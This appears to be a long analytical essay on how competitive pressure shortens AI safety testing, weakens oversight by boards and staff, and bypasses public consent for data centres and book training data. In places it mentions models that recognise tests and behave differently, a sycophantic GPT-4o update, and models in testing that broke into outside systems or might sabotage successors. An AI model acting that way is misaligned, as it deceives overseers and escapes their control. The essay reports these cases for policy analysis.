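Automated tests look for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and more computers don't fix that. The testers who found worrying abilities in GPT-4 after two months were exploring the model instead. OpenAI also reports that its newer models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may pass it repeatedly and behave differently with real users. People then have to make the test more realistic or find another kind of evidence, which is slow. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes a field whose work for Anthropic and OpenAI is expanding amid doubts about the state of its science.

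Some safety work also takes a certain amount of time whatever the staffing:

- Repairs have to come after the discovery of a fault, and a new test after the repair. Changing a model to fix one behaviour can alter others.
- If the worry is what an agent does after two weeks of continuous work, the test takes about two weeks. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, names long tasks, memory and swarms of agents as sources of problems that are hard to find quickly.
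- Effects on people build up gradually. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in automated tests and short trials with users, and OpenAI later said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.
- Others need time to prepare. If a model is good at finding security holes, software companies have to repair their products before criminals can use it.

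Other faults are so rare that neither more testers nor more weeks will find them before release. In April 2021, American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of a dangerous kind of blood clot among about 6.8 million people. The trial had given the vaccine to roughly 22,000 volunteers, so at that rate it had about a 2% chance of including even one case. For faults this rare, an AI lab needs to release a model gradually, monitor it closely and be able to withdraw it.

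Whether a few days of testing is enough depends on what happened beforehand and what the lab is looking for. A week can be enough for a small update to a model that testers have followed for months, but it cannot be enough for the first model that works alone for weeks at a time. Journalists can usually find out the number of days between the finished model and the launch, but that number is a rough guide at best. The last day on which a bad result could still have changed the release would be more informative.

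Several people have proposed minimum waiting times for this reason. annawang suggests that labs initially wait 10 days before using a new model internally for anything except safety testing, perhaps rising to 90 days as models become harder to assess. Amodei has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed it by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. A 37-day delay is small compared with the total time to superintelligence, but it could be a third or more of the lead of a lab that is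 only two or three months ahead and waits alone.

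## Boards, reviewers and dissenting staff under time pressure

Testers can find a fault early enough to fix it and still see the model released unchanged, because they seldom decide whether to release it. Directors, safety reviewers and managers make that decision, sometimes against the advice of employees who think the company is making a mistake. Time pressure makes it harder for anyone who disagrees to change the outcome.

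### What an objection needs

People who object need information, meaning that they know what the organisation is about to do and what it has learned about the risks. They need time to speak before the decision becomes irreversible, or so expensive to reverse that nobody will. Someone with the power to stop the work must also be willing to use it. If one of these is missing the others are useless, so the chances multiply:

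chance that a sound objection succeeds = chance that objectors know enough × chance that they speak in time × chance that someone stops the work

If each of the three conditions has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, a sound objection succeeds about half the time (51%). At 60% each, that falls to 22%. Time pressure can therefore make most sound objections fail even when nobody behaves scandalously.

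In a race, boards, reviewers and staff have less information, mainly because a company that hides its plans from a rival usually tells fewer of its own people too. They have less time to change a plan than the schedule shows, since every announcement and customer contract makes it harder to reverse. Delaying a launch also becomes a bigger personal risk, because the manager responsible takes the blame if a competitor gets ahead, while nobody sees the accident that the delay prevented.

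Deliberation also has drawbacks, and some objections are wrong. The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is a useful case because its leaders had strong reasons to hurry and some of its scientists objected during the work.

### The race with Germany

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938, so it was reasonable to fear a German bomb. In June 1945, a committee under the physicist James Franck at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote that the "compelling reason" for working so fast had been the fear that Germany could make the weapon and would have no scruples about using it (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*).

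By then, the fear had been out of date for about half a year. In November 1944 Alsos, an American intelligence team that followed the Allied armies through Europe, found papers in Strasbourg showing that German work was still at an early stage. Stan Norris, a biographer of the project's commander, General Leslie Groves, says Groves was finally convinced at the end of that month or the start of December. In a comment on a post by the historian Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Norris adds that Groves tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working.

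Franck and his colleagues' own account supports this. They wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe, in May 1945. If they meant that literally, they spent about five months hurrying to win a race that their commander knew was over. But they were defending their motives and may have exaggerated how long the fear lasted.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory with the British team in early 1944. He told the National Security Archive in 1998 that he had doubted the German threat from the start, because he could see how enormous an effort the bomb required even of the Americans. He stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. Late in 1944 James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain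 on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat's departure started no debate. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, he recalled that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. He and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore did not learn that he had questioned why they were still building the bomb, and they lost the person most likely to raise that question with them.

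Rotblat told this story 40 years later and said he had left out personal matters of some importance. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks Rotblat was partly pushed out. Groves was quarrelling with the British about French scientists on the project, and it suited Chadwick to remove team members who weren't British citizens. Rotblat also went on teaching nuclear physics for several years to people who would work on Britain's bomb. He may well have had moral reasons for leaving while others found his departure convenient. Almost nobody followed him, and OSTI, a US Energy Department office, calls him the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos on moral grounds.

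### Why the work went on

Rotblat asked other scientists why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat judged that most of the scientists had no moral worries and were content to let others decide.

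The government's main reason was the war with Japan. Soldiers and civilians were dying every day, and American commanders were planning an invasion. The project's cost, about $2 billion, added to the pressure. Franck and his colleagues felt they had to answer the argument that Congress and the public would expect a return on the money.

Groves may already have had another rival in mind. Rotblat recalled him saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Wellerstein finds the story plausible, if a little too perfect. Norris points out that Rotblat stayed for another eight months, so the remark probably was not why he left.

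Fear of Germany explains why the Manhattan Project began and grew so fast, but not its pace in 1945. By then the project had factories, a budget, thousands of staff and a war to end, and these were enough to keep it going. Similarly, an AI lab whose closest competitor dropped out would still have its data centres, its customers and researchers curious about what the next model could do.

### Two appeals in the summer of 1945

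Franck's committee finished its report on 11 June 1945. Its seven members proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Under their proposal, the United States could then use the bomb against Japan if Japan refused to surrender and both the United Nations and the American public approved. The members feared that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons.

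The committee also had an argument for people who thought such control was hopeless. The first use of the bomb would start an arms race, so a country that wanted to stay ahead should delay using it while building up its stockpile. The committee guessed that other nations would then need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, but its spies had already told it about the project, so keeping the bomb secret would probably have gained less time than the committee hoped.

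Franck took the report to Washington the next day. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago work, attached a note objecting that the committee had not counted the lives that using the bomb might save. Compton also sat on the panel of four scientists who advised the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up to consider how to use the bomb. On 16 June, in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote that they could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". On 21 June the Interim Committee stood by its earlier advice to use the bomb.

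The proposal for a demonstration therefore received an answer within ten days, and there were serious reasons to reject it. The bomb might fail in front of observers, a demonstration might not impress Japan's leaders, and the United States had very few bombs to spare. Arms Control Wonk (2011) writes that Stimson and his advisers found the committee's recommendations unpersuasive, though it is unclear whether Stimson read the report himself.

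But each group lacked some of the information it needed. Franck's committee did not know the plans for the war against Japan. The four scientists on the panel admitted that they had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems, and Oppenheimer said years later that they had known little about the military situation in Japan. The people who knew about the war learned about the untested weapon from the scientists in charge of building it.

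Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the project and served on Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Harry Truman directly. He and 69 others in Chicago signed a petition dated 17 July, the day after the first successful test. They asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

Szilard sent the petition through official channels, as Compton had asked. It reached Groves on 25 July, the day the army ordered the first bomb dropped as soon as weather allowed after about 3 August. Groves kept it for a week before sending it to Stimson's office. Truman was in Europe and almost certainly never saw it.

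| Objection | Time before Hiroshima | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Rotblat leaves, 24 December 1944 | 32 weeks | Chadwick and the security staff |
| Franck Report, 11 June 1945 | 8 weeks | Stimson's office and his advisers, who rejected the proposal |
| Szilard's petition, 17 July 1945 | 3 weeks | Groves, then Stimson's office |

Rotblat had the most time to object but the smallest audience. Szilard's petition had 69 co-signers, though he had hardly any time left. More weeks might not have changed the result, since the Interim Committee considered a demonstration and rejected it. The petition is better evidence that hurry blocked an objection, because an officer who wanted the bomb used could defeat it by holding it for a week.

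### How OpenAI's board heard about ChatGPT

In 2022 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Its job was to put the organisation's mission, that AI should benefit humanity, ahead of profit. Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist who was a director until November 2023, said in an interview in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT in advance and that its members "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter."

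She repeated this in sworn testimony heard in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in The Verge that she had not been surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of notice. The two witnesses agree that the board lacked notice, although neither is neutral, since Toner had voted to fire Sam Altman and Zilis is close to Musk.

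OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, responded to Toner's interview by saying he was disappointed that she continued to revisit these issues, but he did not address ChatGPT. Soon afterwards, he and another director, Larry Summers, wrote in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

That is a reasonable defence, because few people expected ChatGPT to become so popular. It also shows how much the board depended on managers to decide what was worth mentioning. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI did give Microsoft, its commercial partner, a few weeks' notice. If fear of competitors hurried the launch, OpenAI's leaders also had some idea that the launch mattered.

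Time pressure doesn't explain the silence well, though, because even a team with 13 days to build a product has time to email its directors. Toner also says the board had gone without information for years, including periods when there was no launch to rush.

Toner's more serious complaint is that Altman gave the board inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about the company's few formal safety processes. Directors who wrongly believe that a review has taken place have no reason to ask about it, whereas they can still ask questions about a product they hear about late. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Altman rejected the general charge of dishonesty in court, denying that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" and saying he believed himself to be honest.

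### A test that skipped the review

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, told the New York Times that the company's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. He gave the example of a version of Bing that Microsoft quietly tested in India in 2022, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that the board did not approve the test beforehand and, after learning of it, did nothing to stop a wider release (Roose, 2024).

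Microsoft first denied the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article came out, it confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It said the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and had an anonymous hotline for employees. In the remarks Roose quotes, she did not address the test.

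Before the reversal, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and that Microsoft denied it. That was fair at the time, but Kokotajlo's information, though second-hand, turned out to be right, and Microsoft's official statement was wrong.

Approval after a test has begun is worth less than approval before it. Reviewers have more information by then, but they can no longer prevent the first users from using the model, and saying no means stopping a test that is already running.

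Competition might explain why Microsoft skipped the review, but there is little evidence that it does. The test began in 2022, before the rush that followed ChatGPT, and somebody may have overlooked the rule. The later rollout of the Bing chatbot is easier to link to competition, because Microsoft was trying to take search users from Google. According to Business Standard, OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of adding GPT-4 so soon, which suggests that a lab's caution can achieve little if its partner is in more of a hurry.

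OpenAI has since changed who can stop a release. In December 2023 it published a plan that let executives decide whether a model was safe and let the board reverse their decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, describes a new Safety and Security Committee with Altman among its leaders, so he would have been helping to review his own decisions. Altman left the committee in September 2024, when OpenAI gave it the authority to delay a release.

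### What happened when the board used its power

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

Toner testified that the reason for the decision was a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour. Taylor said the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the events and concluded that the decision did not rest on concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Although the dispute was not about a particular model, it tested whether a board with the formal power to overrule a chief executive could use it.

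In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, OpenAI's former chief scientist confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. Toner said that two executives had also given the board screenshots and documents. The four directors discussed this material for several weeks and told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. The staff therefore learned of the decision without seeing the evidence for it. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had also complained about Altman, testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust.

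More than 95% of employees asked for Altman's return, according to Taylor. Toner said some did so because they were about to make a lot of money from a sale of shares, some because they feared retaliation from Altman, and many because they did not want the company to collapse. Microsoft had also offered to hire anyone who left.

Competition had not caused the dispute, but it gave the employees much of their leverage. The directors could remove Altman but could not stop nearly the whole staff from continuing the same work at another company. A board that wants to halt a dangerous project faces the same problem if the people and money behind it can move to a rival within days.

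### Resignations: Leike and Coxon

Employees who disagree with their company usually have even less power than its directors. Kokotajlo told Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". He said that Altman claimed to agree but that not much changed, and Kokotajlo quit in April 2024.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned the next month, days after the launch of GPT-4o. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time and had reached a breaking point. Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks.

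Leike knew what the team he ran needed and spent months asking for chips, but he had no power to make anyone provide them. His resignation is stronger evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of the reason for them, which may not have been competition.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the race between AI companies. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that "Neither company is acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had absorbed this but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to do it.

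He was more specific in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about where the competition would lead. He thought labs under pressure to race would "have to cut corners" or leave out some of their checks on the models. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which people could use to justify pushing ahead. Shaya Zarkesh made a similar point about distrust of competitors in his letter two months later.

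The interview is compatible with the resignation post, since someone can think it irresponsible to build superintelligence at this speed without having seen a colleague break a safety rule. What Coxon saw counts in Anthropic's favour, because he had just attacked the company in public and had good reason to mention a skipped test if he knew of one. But four months in a research job would not show him every decision. His prediction rests on reasoning about incentives rather than observation, and "have to" is too strong. In most of the models of AI races, pressure lowers the level of safety that a lab chooses, but a lab with a large enough lead can choose not to cut corners.

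### When the model stays inside the company

By November 2026, the argument had moved from whether labs tested their models long enough to whether they should release the strongest ones at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed such models could be safe to release.

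The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, some wanted the companies to stop training new models, and others discussed whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, citing delays it had accepted in pretraining a recent model so that it could improve security.

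Keeping a model internal prevents some harm, because criminals can't easily use it and the lab can switch it off without cutting off customers. But a lab exposes itself and others to risk at several points before release.

| Decision | What the lab knows by then | What can go wrong once it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Start training | How earlier models behaved | The model learns to cheat or to hide its reasoning |
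| Let the model act in tests | How unfinished versions behaved | The model breaks out of the test and attacks real systems |
| Use the model for AI research | Results of internal tests | The model puts errors or sabotage into its successors |
| Release the model | Results from months of internal use | Customers misuse it, or it harms people outside the lab |

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. If a lab uses a model to design the next one, the decision to start using that model internally may matter more than the decision to sell it.

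A board that reviews only releases first gets involved at the stage in the bottom row of the table. If the lab never releases the model, the board never reviews it, even though employees may use it every day. Directors who want to decide while they still have a choice need to review the start of training and the first internal use. They will know less then than before a launch, so they may have to approve in steps, giving the model fewer permissions and setting a date for the next review.

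A lab that withholds a model no longer has to beat a rival's launch date, but it still has to cover its costs. It may also feel more pressure to use the model for research, since a rival could be doing the same with its own internal model. Fewer people outside the company would know enough to object. Keeping a model internal is safer than releasing it in some ways, but good decisions then depend almost entirely on the lab's own staff and directors.

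### How far to trust people who leave and people who stay

Much of the evidence about deliberation inside AI labs comes from people who quit, who are not a representative sample of staff. Suppose that 10% of a lab's employees are seriously worried about safety, and that each year 20% of the worried employees leave but only 4% of the others do. Worried people then make up 36% of those who leave, so a journalist who interviewed only former employees would find more than three times the actual rate of worry.

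Departures also change the balance of opinion inside the lab. With the same numbers and no new hires, the worried share of the staff falls from 10% to 6% in three years without anybody changing their mind. A resignation may be a powerful public statement, but it leaves fewer people to object inside the lab.

The people who stay may also give a misleading impression. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the standard exit papers included a promise never to criticise the company, and employees who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the clause after Vox revealed it in May 2024. Confidentiality duties can still prevent people from giving the details that would make a complaint convincing.

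Money can also affect people after they leave. Todor Markov was one of 12 former OpenAI employees who supported part of Musk's case against the company. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, but he still has shares in OpenAI. He criticised both companies, so his investments don't explain much of his criticism.

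Worry about AI development is not limited to people who leave the labs, and testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. Two Anthropic team leaders publicly backed part of what Coxon said while they still worked there. Evan Hubinger wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had already signed a letter asking for ways to slow down.

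These statements are good evidence of what people inside the labs believe and why they think their employers keep going, but much weaker evidence that competition changed a particular decision. Showing that requires a claim somebody can check, such as Kokotajlo's about the test in India. The anonymous sources in Mills's article described debates without saying how many employees took each side.

In July 1945, Compton's laboratory polled 150 of its scientists on how to use the bomb. Only 15% wanted to use it in whatever way was militarily most effective, while 46% chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender. That wording could cover anything from an empty bay to a city, so officials could interpret the result as they liked. An AI lab could poll all its staff anonymously, with clearer options, on whether to train, use or release a particular model, and give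 its directors the full count before they decide.

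## The consent of people affected by fast development

Employees and directors can at least argue with a company's decisions from the inside, but most people affected by AI development cannot. Residents near a planned data centre, or writers whose books a lab uses for training, may hear about a decision only after the company has acted on it.

### Who can agree on whose behalf

To consent is to agree to something you understand and could have refused. The clearest case is individual consent, as when a volunteer in Pfizer's vaccine trial learned about the risks and signed a form before getting an injection. A community can also agree through its local government, as when a city council approves a factory. Residents who dislike the decision have to live with it, but they can speak at the meeting and vote the councillors out. Democratic authorisation covers more people. A legislature or governor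 sets rules for an activity, such as testing self-driving cars on public roads, and everyone in the state shares the risk.

Asking people for consent takes time. If a lab wanted permission to use 480,000 books and needed ten minutes to find and write to each author, the work would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 years for one full-time employee. A hundred employees could do it in about five months, but many frontier labs lead their closest rival by less than that.

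Asking people for consent also gives them a veto. A developer who needs land from 20 owners, each with a 95% chance of selling, has a 36% chance of getting all of it. The last owner can hold out for most of the project's profit. A council vote avoids the holdout problem, but it can stop the whole project.

Once a data centre is running or a lab has trained a model, people who object can usually get money but not the outcome they wanted. A company that highly values being first will therefore be tempted to go ahead without their consent and settle later, because the settlement may cost less than the delay.

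### How developers keep data centres secret

Quartz (2026) describes how developers usually acquire land. A developer sets up a shell company under a different name to hide the real buyer. Intermediaries negotiate with landowners, and the developer buys options, which give it the right to purchase land later at a fixed price. Local officials sign nondisclosure agreements that stop them from telling the public what they know.

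Local officials commonly sign nondisclosure agreements about proposed data centers. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found that in most of them officials had signed agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. Eric Bonds, a sociologist in Virginia, and a colleague found agreements in at least 25 of the 31 projects they surveyed there, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* gives the same figures for localities rather than projects. Officials sometimes keep projects secret without an agreement. PBS Wisconsin's *At least four local governments in Wisconsin signed data center secrecy deals* reports that officials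 also kept quiet in the other three communities with large projects pending.

Companies and officials say they need confidentiality to protect business secrets and negotiate freely. This is partly justified, since a landowner who knows that Meta is buying will ask for more, and a competitor who learns where Meta is building can estimate its future capacity. The Los Angeles Times (2019) found Google using shell companies and nondisclosure agreements for its data centres more than three years before ChatGPT. The secrecy therefore predates the AI race, but the race greatly increased the number and size of the projects and made each month of delay more expensive.

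### One site from proposal to vote

Piqua is a city of about 20,000 people in western Ohio. Slides that officials showed on 3 November 2025, *Piqua I-75 Exit 78 Business and Industrial Park* (City of Piqua, 2025), date the company's interest to 2024. That year the city commission also added data centres to the permitted uses of heavy industrial land, and nobody from the public commented.

The slides outlined a plan for two large buildings on 607 acres. The company would invest $1 billion, spend another $78 million on infrastructure, and pay for the water and power improvements it needed. Construction would employ more than 1,000 people at its peak, but the project would create only 50 permanent jobs, or one for every $20 million of investment. The buildings would be exempt from the usual property tax increase for 15 years, and the city and schools would receive payments instead.

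The commission approved the deal that same day as an emergency measure. In Ohio, such measures take effect immediately and opponents generally can't force a referendum on them. Residents still did not know who the developer was, because the city had signed a nondisclosure agreement with a company called J5 LLC.

Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* identified Meta as the owner from a corporate filing in Nevada. J5 had listed a building at Meta's headquarters as its address, and its manager had been a senior lawyer at Facebook. By then, more than 2,500 people had signed an online petition against the project, citing water, noise and energy costs.

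The city named Meta only in August 2026, when it announced that the company had pledged $8 million for fire engines, police cars and other emergency equipment. At about the same time, the commission approved an agreement to supply the site with power. According to local broadcaster WHIO, the vice mayor, Frank DeBrosse, said the city had long yearned for someone "to take a chance on us". The head of Save Piqua, a residents' group, replied that the money was not a gift, since Meta was only covering its own liability.

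On 3 November 2026, exactly a year after the emergency vote, residents removed DeBrosse, the mayor and a third commissioner from office, as WHIO's *ELECTION 2026* (2026) reports. They also voted to ban data centres, according to *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (Ali, 2026). The ban may come too late to stop Meta, because the city had already signed development and water agreements with J5.

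Hurry explains only part of this. The company and the city had at least ten months between the first expression of interest and the emergency vote, long enough to hold public meetings and even a ballot. Secrecy probably saved less time than it seems to have, and it mainly kept residents from objecting while their objections could still have changed the deal.

Local governments that ask for more information can also be sued. The Texas Tribune reports that a developer sued Hood County, Texas, after the county rejected a plan that did not explain where the site's water would come from.

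### The votes of November 2026

Piqua's ban was one of many. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Other counts differ slightly. *After the midterms, Big Tech's AI data center problem* (Herrera, 2026) cites a firm that found that the industry lost 37 of the 38 contests with complete results.

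The data centre measures varied a lot in strength. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 in Ohio, where some cities banned all data centres and others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Some of the seven Illinois votes were advisory, so officials can ignore them. A Wisconsin city will require a public vote on any development that costs more than $450 million.

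Supporters of data centres point to construction work, investment, new infrastructure and property tax revenue. Opponents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland, and some object to the process as much as the buildings. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the votes to an older demand by Black environmental activists, including opponents of xAI's Memphis site, for a real say in whether polluting facilities come to their neighbourhoods.

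Forty defeats out of 41 somewhat exaggerates the opposition, because citizens had started more than half of the measures and were likely to do so where people were already angry. But the margins were large, with 77% of voters in these contests rejecting data centre development, according to Mahoney. An NBC exit poll that Stanciuc cites found that 76% of voters would oppose a new data centre in their own community. The poll doesn't have the same bias, but it doesn't show whether people want data centres somewhere else.

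Many of these votes also came late. Ballotpedia reports that the council in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle in August 2025, and residents responded with a ballot initiative. The initiative passed by about two to one in April 2026, but it restricts future projects, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026).

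Developers may end up building more slowly than if they had asked for residents' consent. Herrera cites an estimate that local opposition disrupted at least 45 projects worth about $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A company can gain by rushing one approval while making residents elsewhere more suspicious of the whole industry.

### Books and videos

Writers are easier to identify than the neighbours of a data centre, because their names are on their books. Labs wanted books because long, edited text helps a model learn to write and reason well. Court cases have made public some of what lab employees said about obtaining these books.

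Meta first tried to buy permission to use books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by 13 authors, Judge Vince Chhabria recounts that Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences but found that publishers often did not hold the necessary rights, which belonged to individual authors. In spring 2023, after the question went to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta turned to books from LibGen, an online library of pirated works.

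According to messages that The Atlantic published in March 2025, Meta employees gave several reasons for not licensing books. One called a possible licensing deal "unreasonably expensive", and a manager complained that suppliers took "like 4+ weeks to deliver data". An engineering director worried that licensing even one book would weaken the company's legal argument that it didn't need permission.

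In an email that The Verge reported on in January 2025, a Meta product director wrote that LibGen was essential for matching the best models. He said he knew "through word of mouth" that OpenAI and Mistral, a French lab, were using it, though neither company had confirmed this. The New York Times had earlier reported on recordings of 2023 meetings in which Meta managers said that negotiating licences would take too long. One executive suggested that Meta could follow the "market precedent" OpenAI had set by using copyrighted material.

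These private messages and recordings are among the best evidence that competition affected a lab's decision. They don't show that Meta would have waited for permission without rivals, since a monopoly would also want free books. But a rumour about competitors evidently helped make the decision seem normal.

The same New York Times investigation found that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, although some employees thought this might break YouTube's rules. Some people at Google, which owns YouTube, reportedly knew but did not object, partly because Google had also trained models on transcripts of its users' videos. Google said it did not know about OpenAI's practices and that its own use of transcripts followed its agreements with creators.

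In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. He wrote that the company could have bought books but preferred to avoid what Amodei had called the "legal/practice/business slog". This is good evidence that Anthropic wanted to save time and trouble, but weak evidence that it was responding to competitive pressure, because it made most of the downloads in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

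### What the judges decided

Both judges ruled in June 2025, two days apart. American law lets people use copyrighted work without permission if the use is fair, which depends partly on whether it serves a new purpose and whether it damages the market for the original. The judges took different approaches to whether a lab may obtain a book from a pirate site, which is a separate question from whether it may train on the book.

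| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on the books | Fair use | Fair use in this case, because the authors offered too little evidence of market harm |
| Scanning books the company had bought | Fair use | Not at issue |
| Downloading pirated copies | Not fair use where Anthropic kept them for a general library | Part of the training use, so also fair in this case |
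| Left undecided | How much Anthropic owed for the pirated library | Whether Meta illegally shared copies with others while downloading them |

Chhabria stressed that his decision covered only the 13 authors. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because models could flood the market with competing books. So neither ruling gives labs a general right to use whatever they find, or gives authors a general right to refuse.

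### Does paying later deter anyone?

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over its pirated library. The settlement covered about 482,460 books, so

$1.5 billion ÷ 482,460 = about $3,109 per book

before lawyers' fees, with authors usually sharing the payment with their publishers. Most of the seven million files earned nobody anything. Many were duplicates, and others were books whose owners had not registered the copyright in time.

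The table compares the settlement with what Anthropic might have paid to buy or license the books. The price of a copy is an assumption. The licence fee is what HarperCollins offered authors in 2024 for a three-year deal with a technology company, which each author could accept or decline.

| | Per book | For 482,460 books |
|---|---|---|
| Buying one copy | $20 | $10 million |
| Lowest ordinary damages under the law | $750 | $362 million |
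| The settlement | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 | $2.4 billion |
| Highest damages for deliberate infringement | $150,000 | $72 billion |

Anthropic paid less in the settlement than licences at HarperCollins's price would have cost, but over 150 times the price of buying the books. Alsup had ruled that a lab may buy books, scan them and train on them, so a sensible company will now buy its copies. Anthropic had already switched to buying printed books in 2024 and spent many millions of dollars on them. The settlement strongly deters piracy but gives labs little reason to ask authors for permission.

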